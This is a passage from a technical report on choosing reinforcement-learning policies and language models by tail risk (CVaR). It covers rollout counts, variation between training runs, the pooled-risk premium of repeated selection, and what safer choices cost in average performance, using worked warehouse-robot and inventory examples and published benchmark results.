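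expected number of rollouts ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / V.

V is the evidence that an average rollout provides against the most plausible alternative in which a different candidate is best. This evidence is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely a return is under the true distribution than under the alternative. V is defined for the division of rollouts among the candidates that maximizes this evidence, so calculating V also gives that division.

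For A and B at α = 5%, with −50 as the lowest possible return, the calculation is short. B truly has the higher CVaR, 8 against −2. In the closest alternative world, both have a CVaR of about 4.8. There, A fails in 0.43% of rollouts instead of 1%, and B has failures at −50 in 0.27% of rollouts that no test has yet revealed. Each rollout of either policy provides about 0.0027 units of evidence against this world. With a 5% chance of error, the minimum is

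ln(1/0.2) / 0.00274 ≈ 590 rollouts in total.

The best division gives about 44% of them to A and 56% to B. B gets the larger share because the evaluator has to rule out failures that B has never shown.

Adding C hardly changes the total number of rollouts needed. C returns zero half the time, so a few rollouts are enough to show that its CVaR isn't close to B's, and the best allocation gives it less than 1% of the total. Dividing the rollouts equally among the three policies would raise the minimum to about 890, mostly because C would get far more than it needs.

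The evaluator doesn't know the true distributions, so after each stage the method of Agrawal and colleagues calculates the best shares of rollouts as if the observed returns were the true distributions. It then runs the candidates that have had less than their share. It also gives every candidate a small number of rollouts, in case early results are misleading. The test stops when the evidence against every alternative exceeds a threshold. The same approach works for a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR.

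This stopping rule protects the evaluator from being misled by a clean record better than ranking by bounds does. To declare A better than B while A has no failures, the evaluator needs about 1,800 clean rollouts, enough to show a CVaR of at least 8. A's chance of producing them is about one in 70 million.

The method's average number of rollouts approaches the theoretical minimum as δ shrinks towards zero, but at ordinary confidence levels the stopping threshold can add a great deal. It is

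ln((K − 1)/δ) + 5 ln(n + 1) + 2,

where n is the number of rollouts so far. In the paper's simulated comparison of three heavy-tailed candidates, 1/V was 49.7. At δ = 5%, the minimum is then about 80 rollouts, while the expected evidence reaches the threshold only after about 2,200. The researchers conclude that the simulated averages closely match the lower bound, especially after adjusting for the extra terms in the threshold, but at this δ the extra terms make up most of the total. For A and B, the same calculation gives about 20,000 rollouts instead of 590. The simulation also used the worst 40% of outcomes, which are much easier to estimate than the worst 5%.

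The guarantee requires a limit on some moment of order greater than one of the returns, as do the bounds for a single policy with no known worst return. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any method that keeps its chance of error below δ needs an infinite number of rollouts on average.

The limit can't be determined from the data either, because two distributions can be almost indistinguishable in a test and have very different moments. As a practical workaround, the paper suggests estimating the moment from the observed returns and adding a generous margin. For a policy like A, an estimate from a clean record would be too low. In the simulations, the number of rollouts was sensitive to the limit, so a generous margin makes the test longer. The average test length also grew in proportion to the number of candidates.

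The evaluator can sometimes choose a winner by comparing means, which takes far fewer rollouts than estimating tails. This works if all the candidates' returns follow one family of distributions that differ in a single parameter, such as normal distributions with the same spread, because the candidate with the best mean then also has the best CVaR. But A and B don't belong to such a family, and the evaluator can't tell from a test with no failures whether other candidates do.

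## Risk from training runs and from the selection itself

The bounds so far apply to one finished policy, but chance also affects training and selection. Training the same recipe (the algorithm, data and settings) twice can produce a good policy and a bad one, and repeating a test can change which candidate is selected. An evaluator can therefore measure the tail of three distributions: one policy's outcomes, the results of repeated training, and the results of repeated selection.

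| What varies | One observation | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts of a fixed policy | Return of one rollout | Which finished policy to deploy |
| Training runs of one recipe | Performance of one final policy | Which recipe to use, and how often to train it |
| Rounds of testing, selecting and deploying | Return of whichever policy won that round | Which selection procedure to adopt |

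A warehouse that buys one robot controller needs only the rollouts. A developer that retrains its controller every month also needs to know how much the results vary between training runs. A company that runs a new selection test for every warehouse it opens should look at outcomes across all rounds of selection.

### Variation between training runs

In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed measuring reliability over time within a training run, across the final policies of separate runs, and across rollouts of one final policy. For each, they measured spread, usually as the width of the middle half of the results, and risk, based on CVaR.

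One study trained five algorithms 30 times each on simulated robot tasks and ran every final policy for 30 rollouts. It also analyzed existing data from four algorithms on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but their final policies did relatively poorly on both measures of reliability across rollouts. On Atari, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though not always by a significant margin.

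The researchers tuned the robot algorithms for final performance, so versions tuned for reliability might rank differently. A 5% tail of thirty rollouts also contains only one and a half returns.

Their measure of risk across runs is the CVaR of the runs' final performance. Each run's final performance is itself an average, so the measure can miss rare failures. Suppose a recipe produces a policy like B in nine runs out of ten and one like A in the tenth. B's mean is 8.5 and A's is 9.4, so the run that produced A looks like the best of the ten. But the pooled rollouts of all ten policies have a 5% CVaR of about 6.8, compared with 8 for a recipe that always produces B. To catch a run like A's, the evaluator has to look at the tail of each policy's rollouts before comparing runs.

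Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained several algorithms 100 times each per task, changing only the random seed. On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, about 30% of the PPO algorithm's runs failed, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean didn't reach the cluster of failed runs near zero. The standard error is even less suitable for measuring this variation, because it shrinks towards zero with more runs while the share of runs that fail stays the same. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles across runs.

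The table gives each algorithm's results over the last 100,000 training steps, as a percentage of the maximum score, averaged over 48 simulated control tasks.

| Algorithm | Mean | Median run | 5th-percentile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.9 | 30.5 | 21.1 |
| SAC | 32.5 | 32.1 | 25.9 |
| TD-MPC | 48.1 | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| TD-MPC2 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 38.7 |

TD-MPC2 has the best mean and median, but TD-MPC has the best 5th percentile, so a developer who can train only once might prefer TD-MPC. Using the 5th percentile doesn't always change the choice. On five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th-percentile run averaged 49% of the scale throughout training, compared with 28% for the 95th-percentile run of the older DQN algorithm.

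Bad runs matter less to a developer who can discard them. If 30% of runs fail, the chance that five runs all fail is about 0.2%, and a pendulum policy that never swings up is easy to recognize. Discarding bad runs doesn't work for a policy like A, which usually looks better than B in a short test.

Few developers can afford 100 training runs. By the same calculation as for clean rollouts, five successful runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their percentiles are less applicable when each run takes a lot of computing, as with large language models.

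Evidence from language models suggests that variation between training runs is too large to ignore. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved a model's score by about twice the sampling error researchers usually quote. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that models trained on the same data with the same settings could differ in measured harmfulness. A tail estimate for one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the tail of a retrained version.

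The random seed affects some robot policies more than others. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four copies of the SmolVLA policy, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten attempts. The main difference was whether the arm started moving. Four copies of another policy, ACT, differed no more than chance would explain.

When comparing recipes, the evaluator should count each training run as one observation, however many rollouts it supplies. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) warns that treating individual evaluation samples as the observations can understate the variation between runs. The paper used four or five runs per recipe, so its test could not produce a p-value below 0.008.

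### Pooling outcomes over repeated selections

Suppose a company opens a warehouse every month. Each time, it runs 100 new rollouts of A, B and C and deploys the policy with the highest estimated 5% CVaR. A wins in the 37% of months when it shows no failures, and B wins in the others, so the average true CVaR of the company's choices is

0.366 × (−2) + 0.634 × 8 = 4.34.

If the company instead pools the returns from all its warehouses, A's failures make up 0.366% of them. The rest of the worst 5% are returns of 8 from warehouses running B, so the pooled CVaR is

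(0.00366 × (−50) + 0.04634 × 8) / 0.05 = 3.75.

Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, call this pooled figure the combined-risk CVaR, because it covers chance in both the test and the deployment. They compare it with the best that someone who knew the true distributions could do, which here is to deploy B every time and get 8. The company falls short by 4.25 points, and the paper's formula divides this into two parts:

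- **Post-sample regret**, 8 − 4.34 = 3.66, is the average loss in CVaR from choosing A instead of B.
- **Sample-risk premium**, 4.34 − 3.75 = 0.59, is the extra loss from pooling the outcomes.

Neither part can be negative. If the criterion is the mean, the premium is always zero, because the average of the selected policies' means equals the mean of the pooled returns. With CVaR the premium can be positive, because the cutoff depends on the distribution. A's own cutoff is 10, but the pooled distribution's is 8. With a cutoff of 8, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives A a score of 8 − 20 × 0.58 = −3.6, which is 1.6 points below A's CVaR. The company deploys A 36.6% of the time, and 0.366 × 1.6 gives the 0.59. Besbes and Rieger prove that the premium is zero exactly when a single cutoff is best for all the policies the procedure selects.

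The premium also differs from the optimizer's curse, which makes the winner's estimate too high. Both 4.34 and 3.75 come from the true distributions, so correcting the winner's estimate would not remove the gap between them.

The table compares several procedures when A and B are the only candidates.

| Procedure | Share of rounds that pick A | Average CVaR of the choices | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
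| Always deploy B | 0% | 8 | 8 |
| Best estimated CVaR, 300 rollouts each | 5% | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Best estimated CVaR, 100 rollouts each | 37% | 4.3 | 3.75 |
| Best observed mean, 100 rollouts each | 92% | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Always deploy A | 100% | −2 | −2 |

Selecting by the mean gives a lower pooled CVaR than always deploying A, even though it sometimes picks B, the safer policy. When A runs everywhere, the tail consists of A's failures and some of its ordinary returns of 10. When B runs in 8% of the warehouses, there are slightly fewer failures, but B's ordinary returns of 8 and a few of its 9s replace those 10s in the tail. The lower returns reduce the tail's average more than having fewer failures raises it.

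One could object that this drop isn't a harm, since nobody is hurt when a warehouse earns 8 instead of 10. An owner who agrees can use a criterion with a fixed cutoff, such as the probability of ruin or the average shortfall below the cutoff. Neither has a premium. The pooled probability of ruin is 0.366 × 1% ≈ 0.37%, the same as the average for the selected policies. The premium matters to an owner whose target is the CVaR of the company's whole record, for example because a lender or regulator assesses that figure.

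The pooled CVaR also assumes that the company runs a separate test for each warehouse. If it tests once and deploys the winner in 100 warehouses, they all run the same policy, so their results don't show how the selection could have turned out differently. To estimate the combined-risk CVaR, the company would have to repeat the selection on new test data.

### A premium when every choice is optimal

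Besbes and Rieger give an example with two actions and a tail level of 50%. The safe action always returns −1, while the risky one returns 0 three quarters of the time and −2 otherwise. Both have a CVaR of −1, so neither choice is a mistake. The selection rule picks the safe action if the risky one would have returned −2 in a single past observation, which happens in a quarter of rounds.

Across many rounds, 9/16 of the outcomes are 0, 4/16 are −1 and 3/16 are −2. The worst half therefore contains all the −2s, all the −1s and a few zeros:

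(3/16 × (−2) + 4/16 × (−1) + 1/16 × 0) / 0.5 = −1.25.

The premium of 0.25 accounts for all of the regret. When CVaR is computed separately for each action, only half of the safe action's −1s count as bad outcomes. When the records are pooled, all of the −1s count, and they replace zeros that were in the risky action's own tail.

More data doesn't always remove the premium. Suppose A's engineers reduce its failure rate to one in 600, which raises its 5% CVaR to exactly 8, the same as B's. However long the test is, A's estimate will be above 8 about half the time, so the company keeps switching between the two policies. The pooled CVaR is then about 7.0, although each policy scores 8 on its own. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, prove that the premium may also never disappear for a shop deciding how much stock to order. For a particular pattern of demand, ordering whatever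 would have been best on past data leads the shop to alternate between the smallest and largest possible orders, both of which are optimal.

A premium can also be large when there is only one best choice and the procedure consistently chooses something close to it. Suppose a shop buys items for $0.50 each, sells them for $1 and throws away what it can't sell. Demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. At a 10% tail level, the best order is 50, with a CVaR of $12.50. Orders of 40 and 60 are nearly as good, each with a CVaR of $12.00. But on an ordinary day, when the shop sells out, the smaller order earns $20 and the larger one $30. If there are many such shops and half order 40 while half order 60, their pooled CVaR is only $9.75, because much of the pooled tail consists of ordinary days at the shops that order 40.

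This is one of Besbes and Rieger's numerical examples, scaled up to dollars. The shop orders the 5% quantile of its past demand, which is the order quantity with the best CVaR on that data.

| Past observations | Average CVaR of the orders | Pooled CVaR | Premium's share of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | $10.2 | $2.7 | 76% |
| 430 | $11.9 | $7.3 | 89% |
| 1,630 | $12.4 | $9.8 | 95% |
| 6,430 | $12.5 | $11.1 | 97% |

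The premium's share rises with more data because the post-sample regret shrinks as 1/n and the premium only as 1/√n. The premium is still a smaller loss in dollars at 6,430 observations, where its share is 97%, than at 110, where its share is 76%.

The other examples use squared error as the loss and a 5% tail level, with 100 to 1,600 observations. The premium made up 74% to 85% of the regret when outcomes followed a truncated exponential distribution, and about 93% when they followed a truncated lognormal one, which has a much heavier tail. In the lognormal case, the premium should in theory approach 418 times the post-sample regret as the number of observations grows. At 1,600 observations it was 14 times, so the limiting ratio is a poor estimate of the ratio in tests of ordinary size.

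These shares come from problems where the decision is a continuous number, such as an order size. Setting a betting stake, or the confidence threshold below which an agent hands a case to a person, is similar. Choosing between A and B is different, because a wrong choice worsens CVaR by 10 points. The premium is then only 14% of the regret, and both parts of the regret disappear once the test is long enough for B to be chosen every time.

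A procedure can reduce the premium by making steadier choices. For the shop, Besbes and Rieger average several neighboring values from the sorted demand record instead of using a single one, so the order changes less from one sample to the next. They prove that the worst-case regret then falls at the best possible rate, n to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. When the criterion is expected profit, the regret falls as n to the power −1/2, and halving it takes four times as much data.

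An evaluator can't average two robot controllers, but can keep the current one unless a challenger's estimate is higher by a margin fixed in advance. In the tie between B and the improved A, suppose B is already in service and A's estimate has to be 1.5 points higher to replace it. With 10,000 rollouts of each, the company would switch in only about one round in 4,000, and the premium would be close to zero. But the margin also delays the switch to a challenger that really is slightly better.

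Steadiness isn't enough, since always deploying A has no premium but a CVaR of −2. In experiments by Besbes and Rieger, ordering rules designed only to minimize the worst-case combined regret often reduced the premium by choosing worse orders. Besbes and Rieger got better results by letting that worst case rise slightly and using the slack to improve the orders.

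## What tail criteria cost in average performance

Choosing a policy by its worst outcomes can mean deploying one with a lower mean return than another candidate. The shortfall is the highest mean return among the candidates minus the chosen policy's mean return. In the running example, it is 0.9 points per rollout for B, 0.4 for C and zero for A.

The loss in average performance from using a tail criterion depends on which candidates are available. Without A, C would have the highest mean, and choosing B would lower the mean by only 0.5. Choosing B or C can even raise the average total over a whole deployment. If A's first failure ends the deployment, A has the lowest expected total of the three over 100 planned rollouts.

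An evaluator can see the trade-off by plotting each candidate's mean against its tail measure.

| Policy | Mean | Cost | 5% CVaR | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.4 | 0 | −2 | 1% |
| C | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 8.5 | 0.9 | 8 | 0% |

None of the three beats another on both the mean and CVaR, so the evaluator keeps all three. The evaluator can drop policy D, which returns 17 or 0, because its CVaR is the same as C's and its mean of 8.5 is lower. If the evaluator plots the chance of ruin instead of CVaR, B can be dropped too, because neither B nor C is ever ruined and C has the higher mean.

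### Weighting the tail or setting a limit

One way to choose from the plot is to score each policy by (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR, where the weight w runs from 0 to 1. The scores are 9.4 − 11.4w for A, 8.5 − 0.5w for B and 9.0 − 9w for C. A scores highest when w is below about 0.083, and B scores highest above that. C never scores highest, because it beats B only when w is below 0.059 and beats A only when w is above 0.167.

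Moving from A to C lowers the mean by 0.4 points and raises CVaR by 2, a loss of 0.2 in mean per point of CVaR. Moving from C to B lowers the mean by 0.5 and raises CVaR by 8, a loss of about 0.06 per point. A weight fixes how much mean the owner will give up for each point of CVaR. An owner willing to give up 0.2 per point to reach C would also give up 0.06 per point to reach B, so no weight selects C.

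On the plot, C lies below the straight line from A to B. At C's mean of 9.0, the line is at a CVaR of 2.4, while C's CVaR is 0. No weighted sum of mean and CVaR can select a candidate below a line between two others, even if that candidate is a sensible choice.

The other way is to set a minimum CVaR and choose the policy with the best mean among those that meet it. If the minimum is above −2 and up to 0, A is ruled out and the choice is C. If it is above 0 and up to 8, the choice is B.

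A limit makes sense when raising CVaR beyond some level doesn't benefit the owner. Suppose the owner must hold a reserve large enough to cover the average of the worst 5% of rollouts, like the deposit in Majumdar and Pavone's example of an agency that certifies robots. A needs a reserve of 2 points, while B and C need none. If holding one point in reserve costs more than 0.2 points per rollout, C is the best choice. B is never the best, because its CVaR of 8 brings no further benefit once the reserve is zero.

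An owner can do better than C on these two measures by choosing between A and B at random for each rollout. Running A in 56% of rollouts and B in the other 44% also gives a mean of 9.0, with a 5% CVaR of about 1.6. This CVaR is lower than the 2.4 on the line because some of B's 8s replace A's 10s in the pooled tail. But about 0.56% of these rollouts end in ruin, and none of C's do. Avoiding ruin is therefore a stronger reason to choose C than its CVaR.

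### A high price for a small gain

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study a machine with six levels of wear. In each period, the operator keeps the machine or replaces it. Keeping it costs an average of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 points at the first five levels, respectively. Replacing it costs an average of 15 at any level and is required at the sixth. Every cost varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. CVaR here covers the worst 10% of single periods in a long run, not the worst runs.

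The example is small enough that the researchers could calculate exact results for all 32 fixed replacement rules. The table shows three of these rules, with costs as negative returns. The middle row and the shares of periods follow from the paper's transition probabilities.

| Operator replaces the machine at | Periods with a replacement | Mean return | 10% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 to 6 | 24% | −6.01 | −15.47 |
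| Levels 5 and 6 | 19% | −6.72 | −15.37 |
| Level 6 only | 14% | −8.13 | −15.22 |

Of the 32 rules, the one in the first row has the best mean and the one in the last row has the best CVaR. Choosing by CVaR instead of by mean lowers the mean by 2.12 points per period, about a third, and improves CVaR by 0.25. That is a loss of roughly 8.5 points of mean for each point of CVaR gained, compared with 0.09 for choosing B over A.

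The gain is so small because replacements fill the tail under every rule. Even an operator who replaces the machine only when forced does so in 14% of periods, more than the 10% that CVaR covers. The tail therefore differs between rules only through random variation in replacement costs. It contains the most expensive 41% of replacements under the rule with the best mean and the most expensive 73% under the rule with the best CVaR, so its average cost is slightly lower under the latter. To get this reduction, the operator runs a badly worn machine, at level 4 or 5, in 44% of periods.

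Few owners would want that exchange, and it would not protect them against a bad year. Over 100 periods, the average total under the last rule is −813, which is worse than the average of the worst 10% of totals under the first rule, roughly −680 by a normal approximation. Wang and colleagues note that their criterion doesn't distinguish isolated expensive periods from clusters of them.

A weighted sum handles this case well. The researchers also tried the score CVaR + 0.3 × mean, which gives CVaR 77% of the weight, and the rule with the best mean won. Among the three rules in the table, the middle one wins once CVaR has about 87% of the weight, and the last one wins above about 91%. A weight can select the middle rule here because the mean lost per point of CVaR gained rises from 6.8 points in the first step to 9.7 in the second.

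### Paying for consistency

In *Beyond Expected Return* (2023), Flageat, Lim and Cully measure a similar trade-off for simulated robots. They score a policy by its mean return minus k times its spread, where the owner chooses k. The spread is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between a return and the median return.

Each type of controller was trained ten times, and every final policy was run 256 times. The table compares two types on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One is trained with SAC, a standard algorithm that maximizes expected return. The other, the consistent controller, is trained with a method that optimizes the average return and its standard deviation together.

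| Random influence | SAC: mean (spread) | Consistent controller: mean (spread) | Cost of consistency | k at which the scores tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 7,269 (1.7) | 5,156 (0.11) | 29% | about 1,300 |
| Noise in actions | 6,752 (119) | 4,790 (0.55) | 29% | about 17 |
| Noise in observations | −184 (56) | 4,644 (0.15) | none | none |

The tradeoff in the first row is poor because SAC's returns already vary little. Half of them lie within 1.7 points of the median, on a mean of 7,269. An owner would prefer the consistent controller only if they valued one point of spread at about 1,300 points of return. Flageat and colleagues use k = 2,000, which reverses the ranking, with the consistent controller scoring 4,865 and SAC 3,646. With noisy actions, the loss in mean return is the same 29%, but the reduction in spread is much larger.

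The median absolute deviation doesn't measure the tail. It is zero for A, because 99% of A's returns equal the median, so A would win at every k. Flageat and colleagues chose the measure because a few extreme results barely affect it, but that is a weakness when those results are the failures that matter. They found similar trends with the standard deviation, which responds to rare failures but also penalizes unusually good results.

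### When the cost is small or zero

With noisy observations, the consistent controller has both the higher mean and the smaller spread, so choosing it doesn't reduce average performance. SAC's policies performed so badly under this noise that avoiding bad runs also raised the average. Wang and colleagues also found no tradeoff when they scheduled a battery that stores renewable energy, because one of the 216 possible schedules had both the best mean and the best CVaR.

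Flageat and colleagues note that the trade-off can't arise if random influences affect every policy's returns in the same way. The return distributions then have the same shape and differ only in position, so the policy with the best mean also has the best tail. This happens when a sensor adds the same random error to every policy's score. A random starting position usually affects policies differently, because some recover from a bad start better than others.

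Choosing by a tail criterion also sacrifices no average performance when one policy has second-order stochastic dominance over the others, because its mean is then at least as high as theirs, as Nitsure and colleagues note.

The hair-color models of Zhai and colleagues are an intermediate case. Choosing among them by accuracy on the worst group lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points and raised accuracy on that group by 8.1 points, a loss of about 0.09 points of average accuracy for each point gained.

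### Language models scored for harm

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares eleven language models by mean and CVaR on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Each model answered every prompt once. Three language models then rated each answer's bias, fairness, ethics and factual soundness without being told which model wrote it.

The ratings give a harm score h between 0 and 1 for each of the four dimensions. The researchers convert each score to −ln(1 − h) and add the four results. A score of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a score of 0.9 contributes 2.3, so severe harm gets disproportionately more weight.

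The table shows the totals as negative returns. The last column is the share of a model's total harm that comes from its worst 5% of prompts, calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Mean | 5% CVaR | Harm from the worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.158 | −1.69 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.449 | −3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.463 | −3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.560 | −3.87 | 35% |
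| Qwen3 235B | −0.589 | −3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | −0.748 | −4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −1.209 | −5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | −1.296 | −5.74 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | −1.322 | −5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.968 | −7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −2.154 | −8.40 | 19% |

The rankings by mean and by CVaR are identical except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first in both, so choosing by CVaR does not lower the mean. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the only candidates, choosing Gemini 1.5 Pro would lower the mean by 0.014 points and raise CVaR by 0.28 points.

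These numbers fit poorly with the paper's headline claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. In the table, no two models differ twofold in CVaR unless their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The two models with the closest means differ by 8% in CVaR. The researchers also write that the models are further apart on CVaR than on the mean. That is true in points but not in relative terms, since the highest mean harm is almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is five times the lowest.

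The results still support the paper's advice to use CVaR to exclude models whose tail is worse than a fixed limit. A limit of −4 would leave five of the eleven models. A bootstrap test could separate 80% of the model pairs by CVaR, and most of the uncertainty was between neighbors in the ranking. The worst 5% contains only about 45 prompts, so Abhishek and colleagues recommend grouping models into risk tiers rather than relying on their exact order.

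Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also candidates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first. Removing individual judges left the ranking stable, but the researchers don't claim that the judges are neutral, and the scores weren't calibrated against human ratings.

More importantly for judging the loss in average performance, both columns measure harm, so a model that refused every request would do well on both. An owner who chooses a cautious model gives up helpful answers, and SHARP doesn't measure helpfulness. To measure that loss, the evaluator has to test how well the models that pass the limit do useful work, as in the chatbot example, where Zollo and colleagues chose the most helpful set of instructions that met a toxicity limit.

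### Benchmarks that convert scores to ranks

Nitsure and colleagues compared 12 language models on how well they followed instructions, using eight automatic measures and 5,000 test items. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts a model's wins against other models regardless of margin. It ranked close to last by every other method, including those based on the tail. This shows a weakness of win rates, but it isn't evidence that tail criteria lower average performance, because a win rate isn't an average return.

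To combine the eight measures, the researchers replace each score with its percentile among the scores of all the models. This puts the measures on one scale but discards how severe a failure is. Suppose an evaluator pools equal numbers of returns from A, B and C and converts them to percentiles. A's ordinary 10 falls at the 83rd percentile, B's 8 at the 34th, C's 0 at the 17th and A's −50 near zero. The 5% CVaR of the percentiles is then about 67 for A, 34 for B and 17 for C, so A has the best tail, and it still would if its −50 were −5,000.

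The conversion hides the trade-off because A now scores better on both the mean and the tail. An evaluator who needs percentiles to combine several measures should therefore check each policy's worst outcomes on the original scales.

Nitsure and colleagues also ranked five models by the toxicity of their output. On the combined set of toxic and harmless prompts, quantiles and tail averages gave the same ranking.

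### One model with an adjustable risk level

A developer who trains a language model to avoid its worst responses has to choose a tail level, and too much caution can make the model less helpful. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026) train one model whose tail level the user can set when using it. They suggest small levels for medical or legal advice and larger ones, closer to the average, for casual conversation or creative writing.

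The model keeps one set of base parameters and several sets of adjustments. A small network computes how to mix the adjustments for the chosen tail level. According to Liu and colleagues, this controls risk more reliably than stating the level in the prompt, and the single model performs about as well as models trained separately for each level. Their tests used models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

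The adjustable level lets the owner give up average performance only where the added caution is worth it. Each setting is then a separate candidate in policy selection, and the evaluator has to test the settings people will use. Liu and colleagues prove that performance between the trained levels can't fall far below the best possible if those levels are close together and the model does well at each one. The proof concerns the training objective, which uses scores from a learned reward model, so it doesn't replace a test of actual harm.

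Their objective also measures a different tail from SHARP's. It computes the CVaR over responses to each prompt, then averages over prompts. Suppose A always tips over the same shelf out of 100 and never any other. The CVaR is −50 for that shelf and 10 for every other shelf, so the average is 9.4, the same as A's mean. The 5% CVaR over all rollouts is −2. Compared with an ordinary average, an average of per-prompt CVaRs gives extra weight to failures that happen by chance on a prompt, but not to failures that happen every time.

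### The cost of a short test

A tail criterion can also lower average performance when the evaluator can't confirm from the available test that a good policy meets it. Suppose the owner requires a 5% CVaR of at least −1, and no return can be below −50. B and C truly meet this limit and A doesn't, so the right choice is C, which gives up 0.4 in average return. The evaluator applies the limit to a lower confidence bound on each policy's CVaR, with a 5% total chance of error across the three candidates.

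| Rollouts of each policy | Policies that usually pass | Selected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none | no policy to deploy |
| 1,000 | B | B | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | B and C | C | 0.4 |

B passes after about 530 rollouts because its ordinary returns of 8 leave a margin for failures that the test may have missed. C needs about 4,100 because its tail consists of zeros, which leave almost no margin. At 1,000 rollouts, 0.5 of the 0.9-point loss in average performance comes from the test being too short. The other 0.4 comes from the limit itself, and only a better candidate can reduce it.

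Whether to run the longer test depends on how long the policy will be in use. If each test rollout loses one point, testing C for another 4,000 rollouts loses 4,000 points. Deploying C instead of B earns 0.5 points more per rollout, which recovers that loss after 8,000 rollouts in service. The evaluator should plan the longer test before testing begins, because extending the test only for candidates that nearly passed weakens the guarantee.

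If the minimum were 0, C would never pass, because its lower bound stays below its true CVaR of 0 however long the test is. An owner who wants policies like C to qualify has to set the minimum slightly below their true CVaR.

The test can also misstate the loss in average performance. After 100 rollouts, the difference between the observed means of A and C has a standard error of about 1.1, nearly three times the true difference of 0.4. If A does not fail during the test, B's mean appears to be 1.5 points below A's instead of 0.9, and B also appears to have a worse tail. An evaluator should therefore report the loss with its uncertainty, especially when a short test makes the safer policy's loss look large.

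### Setting the price

The owner can decide how much mean return they would give up to avoid one failure. The break-even amounts are the penalties from the expected-utility comparison, 40 points for C and 90 for B, beyond the loss already counted in A's mean. An owner may find it easier to decide whether avoiding a tipped shelf is worth another 40 points than to choose a weight between 0 and 1.

Flageat and colleagues suggest rescaling performance and spread to the same range, so that the weight trades one percent of performance for one percent of spread. This makes the weight easier to read, but its meaning then depends on which candidates are compared. Suppose the evaluator rescales the mean and the CVaR so that the best of A, B and C on each measure scores 1 and the worst scores 0. At a weight of 0.4 on CVaR, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4.

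Adding a policy that does nothing and always returns 0 stretches the range of the means from 8.5–9.4 to 0–9.4, so B's rescaled mean rises from 0 to 0.90. B's score rises to 0.94 while A's stays at 0.6, so adding a useless policy changes the winner from A to B. Reporting the loss in mean performance in the original units avoids this problem.

As with the tail level, the owner should decide before seeing the results how much average performance to give up for a given improvement in the tail. Anyone who knows where the candidates lie on the plot can find a weight or a limit that makes a favorite win. If nobody can agree on this tradeoff in advance, the evaluator can report the range of tradeoffs for which each candidate wins.

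### Who pays

The people who lose returns under a cautious policy are often not the people it protects. A warehouse owner who chooses B earns less in every rollout, while the worker next to the shelf avoids the injury. If the returns leave out the injury, the owner will think giving up 0.9 points is too much. A regulator may make the opposite mistake and see no downside to a cap on risk, because the warehouse bears the lost returns.

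The loss in average performance is also easier to see than the benefit. Over 100 runs, A has a 37% chance of earning 1,000 points without a failure, while B earns about 850. The owner's records don't show the failures that B may have avoided. This makes the safer policy hard to defend after a year without failures, even if choosing it was right.

When users can adjust a language model's risk level, the person who sets it may not be the one a harmful response would hurt. Someone who asks for medical advice for themselves is affected by both harmful and overcautious answers, so letting them set the level is reasonable. But when someone asks for help writing about another person, that other person bears the risk. The developer can limit the range of levels for such uses, which puts the developer back in charge of how much average performance to give up for safety.
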